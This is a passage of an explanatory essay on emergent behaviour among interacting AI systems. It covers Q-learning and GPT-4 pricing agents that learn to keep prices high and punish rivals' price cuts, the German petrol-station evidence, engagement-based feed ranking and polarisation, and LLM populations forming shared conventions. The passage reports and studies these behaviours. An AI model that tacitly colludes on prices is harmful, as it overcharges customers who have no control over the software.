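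Calvano and colleagues built pricing programs and let them compete for simulated customers. The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each row represents a situation $s$, the prices both programs charged in the previous period. Each column represents a price $a$ the program could charge now. The number in each cell, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

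After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The discount factor $\delta$ makes later profits count less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. In the main experiment, $\delta$ was 0.95 and $\alpha$ was 0.15.

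This rule can teach a program not to cut its price, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both firms charge a high price and each earns 0.32 per period. Earning this forever is worth $0.32/(1-0.95) = 6.4$. A price cut would earn 0.38 at once, but the rival would respond with low prices for a while, so the best value available in the next situation is only 6.2. The cut is then worth $0.38 + 0.95 \times 6.2 = 6.27$, less than 6.4.

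The program can learn this only by trial. If the cut is listed at 6.6 in its table, it will cut. The first attempt lowers that estimate only to 6.55, and it takes six attempts to bring it below 6.4. A program with thousands of cells in its table therefore learns slowly, and even more slowly if the rival is changing its own behaviour.

A program also learns only about prices it has tried, so it has to experiment. At time $t$ it picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. The main experiment sets $\beta$ to $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so about 14% of prices are still random after 500,000 periods.

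People fixed the list of prices, the learning rule, the amount of experimentation and the profit objective. They gave the programs no knowledge of the market, no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. A program could change nothing outside itself except its own price, but that price became part of the situation its rival faced in the next period.

### Learned punishment

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues needed two benchmarks. The competitive one is the *Bertrand–Nash equilibrium*, in which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The other is the profit that a monopolist would make by setting both prices. The profit-gain index places the observed profit between the two:

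$$\Delta = \frac{\text{observed profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}.$$

Suppose each firm earns a profit of 0.32, where the competitive profit is 0.22 and the monopoly profit is 0.34. Then $\Delta = 0.10/0.12$, or about 0.83, so the firms have captured 83% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Their profit is about 45% above the competitive level. The 83% is not the percentage increase in profits or prices.

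Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

High prices could still mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program cut its own price by about 13%. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit. Across all sessions, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

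After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment, but would not be expected from a system simply drifting back to its resting point. Programs that could not use punishment also gained less. Those with no memory of past prices made only slightly more than the coarse list of prices would have produced anyway. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor to 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, the gain fell to 16%.

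The result held up under several changes to the market, although some reduced the gain considerably.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two firms, with demand that varies at random | 70–80%, depending on the size of the variation |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

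Calvano and colleagues also separated programs that had learned together and gave them new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The programs had learned to coordinate with a particular rival, so the high price was a property of the pair. It therefore meets the test of location for emergent behaviour. It also goes beyond what the designers asked for, since nobody specified the punishment.

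### Slow learning and failed learning

A practical objection is that the programs take too long to settle. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares roughly a million periods with prices at German petrol stations, which change about once an hour, a rate at which a million periods would take about 114 years.

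Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could do much of the training in simulation before using the software. Training in simulation may not carry over, though. The literature review in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when the learned policies moved from the training environment to the market. More advanced algorithms might also shorten the learning period. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests a class of them in the same simulated market and finds that they can learn collusive prices much faster, but only in some runs.

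A deeper objection is that the programs may not be colluding at all. Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it has just tried. If a low price does badly once because the rival happened to be charging even less, the estimate for that price stays low until the program tries it again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports evidence from Asker and colleagues that this way of updating is the main cause of high prices among simple Q-learners. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also reports a study in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude.

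*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes high algorithmic prices from collusion. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction affects whether prices are likely to stay high. If the programs are setting high prices by mistake, a firm with better software could undercut them and take their customers. If they are keeping prices high by punishing price cuts, better software may not help, because a cut would cost the firm more than it earned.

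The evidence favours punishment as the explanation for the high prices set by Calvano and colleagues' programs. In the main experiment, about half the sessions ended with each program playing a best response to the other, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have made. But this result covers only one kind of learner under one set of conditions. Calvano and colleagues said that little was known about the software firms use, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. We need data from a real market to find out whether this happens outside a simulation.

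### German petrol stations

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany makes petrol prices public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used those prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first empirical study of what happens when many competitors adopt such software.

The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers showed their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About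 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available.

Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect profits. A manager who had become more ambitious, for example, might buy the software and also raise prices for reasons unrelated to it. The team therefore used an *instrument*, something that affects adoption but should affect margins only through adoption. Their instrument was whether a brand's headquarters had decided to support the software, perhaps with subsidies. They could not observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in. This approach is sensible, but its results would be misleading if brands changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time as they promoted the software.

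Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at gas stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clark and Ershov, summarising the paper shortly before publication, put the average effect of adoption at roughly 15%. In two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, they put the increase at almost 40% relative to markets where none did. But MSI (2024), announcing a webinar by Ershov, gives 30% for small markets where all competitors adopted.

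These results partly answer both objections. Assad, Clark and colleagues had already reported evidence of higher margins in a September 2020 draft, so the effect appeared within about three years of the software's arrival. If the programs were overpricing by mistake, we would also expect higher margins at lone adopters and at stations without competitors. The pattern suggests that interaction between the programs matters. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. These immediate cuts are similar to the punishment in the simulations.

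The study does not establish that the programs learned to collude by themselves. Assad and colleagues could not see inside the software, so they could not rule out that programmers had written a rule to match every price cut. If programmers did write such a rule, Lee and colleagues' description of trading programs as a society of firms would also fit the petrol stations. Another possible explanation is that competitors bought the same software. Harrington (2024) says that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov explain that a shared program could act as a hub, collecting data from rivals and coordinating their prices. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

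The German case shows that software changed competition, probably through interaction between stations. Whether this was emergent autonomy depends on facts about the software that only its makers and users have.

### Language models as price setters

Language models are already trained when they enter a market, so they do not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used.

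In the main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices over 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 periods. It also wrote down plans and insights, which it received in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

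Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeated that it should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, agents with either version charged more than the competitive price. Agents with the first version charged substantially more than those with the second, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit. When asked, they also said that lower prices usually sell more, so the extra information in the second version does not explain the difference.

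To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a model's stated reasons may not influence what it does, they also reset the runs to earlier points, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the simulation again. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

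This is good evidence that such thoughts can raise prices. But only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, so these thoughts probably aren't the whole explanation, and Fish and colleagues call them a contributing factor. They also found that agents tended to follow a competitor's price down or up for several periods, and that this response faded over time. The pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, and it was stronger under the first version of the instructions.

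The original runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, but the result does not seem specific to older models. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that it also holds for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. It holds when demand is noisy and when the firms or their pricing algorithms differ. In Cournot markets with several products, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) finds the kind of market division described earlier.

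The objection about time is much weaker here, because at one price change per hour, 300 periods last less than two weeks. The objection about failed learning is harder to assess. Agents that sometimes charge more than a monopolist would are clearly making mistakes. But Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices high, while those with low cognitive skills overestimated the profit from undercutting. A better model might therefore be more inclined to avoid price wars.

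With language models, it is also harder to tell where the behaviour comes from. The Q-learners started with no strategy and learned to punish price cuts by interacting with each other. A language model may have picked up a tendency to avoid price wars from its training data, and two copies of the same model would then share it. Fish and colleagues say it remains an open question what in the training causes this tendency. If it does come from training, part of the coordination was present before the agents interacted, which makes this a less clear case of emergence than Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The outcome still depends on both agents, since one that kept its price high while its rival kept undercutting it would lose most of its customers. In both cases, the firms asked only for profit.

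Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. We cannot tell from the experiments how those tools behave, because a commercial system may have different instructions, price limits and human review.

### Why laws about agreements fit badly

Under competition law, authorities usually look for an agreement. Clark and Ershov give two reasons why authorities have concentrated on communication between competitors rather than on high prices. First, it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, because costs or demand might explain it. Second, when people collude, the rules they follow are in their heads. It is much easier to prove that competitors exchanged an email or met in secret.

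Pricing programs can learn to charge customers collusive prices without any agreement between firms. Calvano and colleagues' programs never communicated, and their designers never told them to cooperate. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts such software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

Most court cases have concerned a different situation, in which competitors use the same software. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents, and describe a similar case against hotel operators in Las Vegas. The plaintiffs claimed that the software acted as a hub for coordinating prices. In August 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, holding that the hotels' separate licences for the same software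 did not restrain competition for rooms. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit RealPage's use of private data from competing landlords.

Legislators have also focused on shared software and private data. A US Senate bill from January 2024, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would prohibit pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024). California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and forbids coercing others to adopt its recommended prices.

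These rules could help where a vendor coordinates its customers, but they do little about two separate programs that learn from each other's public prices. The Q-learners had no vendor in common and no private data, and German petrol stations can see each other's prices because the state publishes them. This helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets a program detect a price cut and respond to it.

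American prosecutors have nevertheless warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the Justice Department, who said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company cannot have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This is a reasonable standard for managers, but a firm does not enter into an agreement with its competitors just by understanding its own pricing program.

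Another approach is to regulate how the programs behave. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues propose that courts obtain suspicious programs and test them, which they could never do with human managers. Testing is probably the most promising idea, but testing one program at a time could miss the problem, as it would with the two learners that are each stable alone. A program might also seem to compete fairly when it first faces an unfamiliar rival, so a useful test would have to include the actual competitors' programs and give all the programs time to adapt.

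Rules about the instructions given to language models face a similar difficulty. An inspector could ban the phrase "avoid price wars", but neither version of Fish and colleagues' instructions contained it. A regulator could instead require changes to the learning method. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* proposes adding a penalty to the Q-learning formula, but finds that any such policy has to be tailored to the particular market.

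Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that the law might change if there were stronger evidence of collusion by algorithms. According to Clark and Ershov, one option was to make firms accused of anticompetitive conduct prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and another was to review the liability of outside companies that supply the expertise. Both options would put more responsibility on the people who can inspect the software.

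Economists noticed the effect in public petrol price data after the software had spread. The petrol stations could have noticed their higher margins earlier, and could presumably have gone back to setting prices by hand. But they were earning the extra money, while the drivers who paid it had no control over the software.

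## Recommendation systems that change their users and publishers

A recommendation system chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. A social media feed adapts to what its users do, while users and publishers adapt to the feed. Pricing programs, by contrast, adapt mainly to customers and to one another.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Users react to the posts such a system ranks highest, and their reactions become data for its next predictions.

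Publishers also respond to the recommendation system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 4% of readers comment on a political party's attacks on its opponents, and 2% comment on its policy posts. If the system shows posts to more people when it predicts more comments, an attack might reach 2,000 people and a policy post 1,000. The attack then gets 80 comments and the policy post gets 20. Readers were only twice as likely to comment on the attack, but the party's staff see four times as many comments, so they write more attacks. The system's next round of training data then contains more attacks. This is performative prediction with two groups, readers and publishers, responding to the model instead of one.

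People often conflate three claims about this loop that need different evidence: that ranking changes what people see, that it changes the people themselves, and that it does so because changed people are easier to predict. A feed could fill with angry posts without changing its readers' opinions. It could also change those opinions without making the readers easier to predict.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

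In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to focus less on helping people find relevant content and more on helping them have "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a commercial reason for the change as well. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

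Facebook measured its success with a point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, whether it was part of a friendly conversation or a quarrel. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to how the people involved knew each other. Before multipliers, a photo with 100 likes scored 100 points, and a post with 10 likes and 10 long comments scored 310.

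The change partly achieved what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, time spent on the platform had declined, as the company had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about the change's "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

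Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from posting half positive and half negative content to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Public data support only part of this account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analyzed the main Polish parties' Facebook posts, according to a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2021). A mix of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, but afterward negative posts were more likely to be among the widely shared ones. Yet the opposition party Civic Platform appears to have turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's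 main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' campaigning took place elsewhere. The evidence that Facebook rewarded negative posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that parties in general responded by writing more of them.

Facebook later changed several of the weights. In spring 2020, it reduced a boost for civic and health posts that were likely to spread through chains of reshares, because early tests had shown that this limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the fix to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he would not launch it if it materially reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions. By October 2020, Facebook had cut the weight of the angry emoji from its initial five points to zero. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone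 was to comment on or share political content.

### What people see

Twitter kept a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared this group with users of the personalised feed to measure the effect of ranking, and found that it amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

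In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to study the tone of the posts in their feeds and whether users wanted to see them. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked and chronological feeds, mixed them in random order, and asked participants to rate them.

Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for politics, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted to see.

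Ranking by stated preference would not be a simple solution. When Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the change came from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. A platform with a larger pool of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be happy to read.

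### Opinions, feelings and follows

Participants in that study also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed, but they rated one tweet at a time. To find out whether such feelings last, researchers have to change people's feeds and survey them afterwards.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds on X (formerly Twitter) as they browsed, without the platform's help. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, is a preprint of a study that Science published in 2025. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants spent a week with flagged posts pushed down, and others spent it with extra flagged posts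 inserted. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the warmer group. One treatment cut exposure by 91% while the other raised it by only 23%, so the similar results do not show how the effect grows with exposure. Surveys inside the feed found changes in anger and sadness, but the survey afterwards did not.

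Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off separately.

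| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

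All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on their hostility towards the other party.

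Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to changes in which accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following conservative activists. This also changed what their chronological feeds showed. In a smaller group that had installed a browser extension, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so they probably kept seeing many of the posts that had influenced them.

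The effects probably outlast the algorithm, but this is an inference from two different groups of people. Nobody in the experiment answered the questions before switching the algorithm on, after switching it on, and again after switching it off. People who choose a chronological feed may also be more easily influenced by a ranked one. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

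The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* summarises experiments in which three months of altered ranking changed what people saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably change their political attitudes. One of those experiments replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, so it tested switching the algorithm off among people who had already used it. If follows do preserve the algorithm's effect, they may explain why attitudes did not notably change.

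The experiments show that ranking can change people modestly and in some respects. Gauthier and colleagues' result comes from one platform in one summer, and Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, feelings towards opponents improved within a week of removing the hostile posts, so some effects respond quickly to a better feed.

### Whether changed users are easier to predict

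The evidence for the claim about predictability comes from simulations in Krueger and colleagues' work on auto-induced distributional shift. None of the experiments on Facebook or X tested that claim.

Their results have a simpler explanation. Posts in X's ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that predicts only a user's next reaction would favour popular posts, and some would come from activists whom the user then chose to follow. This might shift the user's opinions even if the system gained nothing from the shift.

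To test the stronger claim, researchers would first have to show that the system's predictions improve for users it has changed, by more than having extra data about them would explain. They would then have to show that this improvement affects which posts the system selects, perhaps by comparing a version rewarded only for the next click with one also rewarded for clicks weeks later. Only a platform could easily run such a test. These systems may have the incentive that the claim describes, but there is no evidence yet that it affects what any of them selects.

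### What a platform can and cannot reverse

A platform keeps direct control over its objective and can switch ranking off altogether. Changing the objective can have large effects. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, was giving news and politics less prominence, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Reactions to news increased again around the 2024 election and after Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Reactions are only a proxy for visibility, and the data end in February 2025, weeks after the reversal. Even so, Meta seems to have been able to reduce the visibility of news and then increase it again.

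The news organisations kept posting at a steady rate throughout, so they had not abandoned Facebook. But the number of posts doesn't measure their tone or where publishers were investing. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change finally convinced them that they could not rely on Facebook for traffic. A publisher that has reorganised its business around that conclusion may not change back just because Facebook restores a ranking weight. A political party that has learned to write successful attacks also keeps that skill. The head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party said in 2021 that the party had not noticed much impact from Facebook's changes.

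X could remove the follows that users added while its algorithm was on, but users chose those accounts, and many would object to losing them. Switching to a chronological feed leaves those follows in place. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed spread users' retweets more evenly among accounts they already retweeted and reduced the total by an average of 1.5 per user. The simulated users could see only those accounts, so the change only redistributed attention within existing relationships.

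This is a weaker case of emergent autonomy than the pricing programs. Nobody at Facebook had asked for angrier politics, and the ranking system, publishers and readers rewarded it only in combination. But the ranking system optimized for the goal Facebook had set, and people did much of the adapting. Facebook's researchers had also reported the problem internally by April 2019. From then on, managers who had been told about the weights' effects were choosing to keep them.

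Facebook could therefore notice the problem and correct at least part of it, but corrections risked reducing engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent or reposting when they moved hostile posts lower in the feed, which suggests that any loss may be small. However, their experiment could not detect a very small loss, which might still matter to a company with nearly three billion users.

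## Language models forming conventions in laboratory populations

People did much of the adapting on Facebook and X, which makes it hard to say what the software contributed. Researchers can remove the people by building a population entirely from language models. They can also run the same population forty times, which nobody can do with a live platform such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

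Many of these experiments concern *conventions*, arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a whole group shares, such as shaking hands. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examines whether language models form conventions without any central instruction.

### The naming game

Ashery and colleagues used the *naming game*, in which two players earn points by choosing the same name. Their standard population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and showed each the same ten letters in a different random order. Each agent chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

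Each agent's prompt also contained a record of its last five interactions, showing both players' choices and the points the agent had earned. The record started empty. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population or a change of partner. Agents earned no points for agreement across the whole group.

People had fixed the letters, the points and the pairing. The agents could change only one thing outside themselves, one another's records, which shaped later choices.

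At first, matches were rare. Several letters were about equally common for a while, then one became more common than the others and soon every agent used it. With three of the four models, this took no more than 15 population rounds, a unit of time that scales with the number of agents. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

The models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old.

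### A bias that first choices do not reveal

Any letter would have worked equally well, but populations settled on some letters more often than others. Sometimes this was because the agents favored one letter from the start. For example, when Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A at the outset, and their populations settled on it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested the pair Q and M, and no model showed a significant preference for either on the first choice. Llama 3.1 agents with empty records chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, yet all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M.

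The imbalance came from how the agents responded to past rounds. A Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its first partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched letters 97.3% of the time. These two habits alone would favour neither letter, because when an M player meets a Q player and both switch, the number of players using each letter stays the same.

A preference for M appeared in the third interaction. Agents that had failed once with each letter returned to M 84.8% of the time if they had played it first, but returned to Q only 45.1% of the time if they had started with Q. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose from 48.7% in the second interaction to 56.3% in the third. From then on, agents met M more often, so playing M earned more points and M spread further.

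The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Llama 3 populations also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations chose M in 26 of 40, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The group's members lacked its bias only when their records were empty. Giving a single agent the right history would reveal the imbalance. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses this fact to simulate populations without querying models live. It relies on tables that give a model's response to every history it could encounter in a game with two words.

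Such tables soon become impractical as the number of letters grows. With two letters, each past round has four possible outcomes, so there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible five-round records. With ten letters, there are $100^5$, or ten billion. A table of responses also doesn't show which records will occur, since that depends on the other agents. The winning letter therefore depends on how the members interact as well as on their individual habits.

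The researchers had chosen a reward that earlier theory and human experiments suggested would lead to agreement, so the agreement was close to what they had set up, even though no prompt asked for it. The preference for M went further beyond the instructions, because nobody had specified it and it did not appear in first choices.

### Overturning a convention

A population that had settled on a letter usually kept it. To see how easily a minority could change this, Ashery and colleagues started with a population that agreed on one letter and made some agents *committed*, so that they always played the other letter. The *critical mass* is the smallest number of committed agents that switches the whole population to their letter.

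| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations preferred M so strongly that they abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude populations, which had shown little preference, were equally hard to move in either direction. In a similar experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

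The lowest and highest figures need some caution. The 2% figure refers to one agent among 48, in three runs, and the agents in those runs remembered only three rounds instead of five. The highest figure, 16 agents out of 24, is a majority, so "minority" is not an accurate term for it.

The researchers noticed the bias because they ran many populations and compared the conventions that won, and they could undo any convention by clearing the agents' records. An operator who could not clear the records might replace a harmful convention by adding committed agents, but would have to know how many to add, which depends on the model and the convention. An outsider could use the same method to impose a convention, a risk that Ashery and colleagues point out.

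Committed agents succeed here because every match earns points. They may do less well where agents are protecting a public position. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 16 of 20 agents private beliefs that conflicted with the group's stated norm, then put all 20 in a group discussion. Between 64% and 94% conformed in public, depending on the model. When an agent then dissented openly, it broke the false consensus less than 26% of the time with seven of the eight models, although most of the group privately agreed with it.

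### Repeats with newer models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the naming game with twelve open models, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Some of the models, such as the Qwen3 family, are newer than those in the original study, but all ran on a single consumer graphics card, so they are far smaller than today's leading systems.

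Ten of the twelve models formed conventions in at least 90% of runs, and the other two never did. Bin Tareaf then tested nine of the ten with committed minorities of 10% to 40%. Two models flipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while the other two did not flip at any size tested. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to flip. Within the Qwen3 family, the version with 32 billion parameters flipped at 20% and the one with 14 billion at 40%.

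The repeat's first design was flawed because every agent saw the names in the same order, which accounted for part of the populations' very quick convergence. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, populations of seven of the eight models still agreed in every run but took between 1.5 and 2.6 times as long. Those of the eighth agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling the list for every agent at every interaction.

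Each of these populations consists of copies of one model, whereas a real ecosystem would probably contain several models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixes models from seven families and finds that the stronger model's convention takes over. The paper attributes this to a tendency, shared by all the models but stronger in larger ones, to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory. A capable model might therefore set a population's conventions without being told to stick to its choice.

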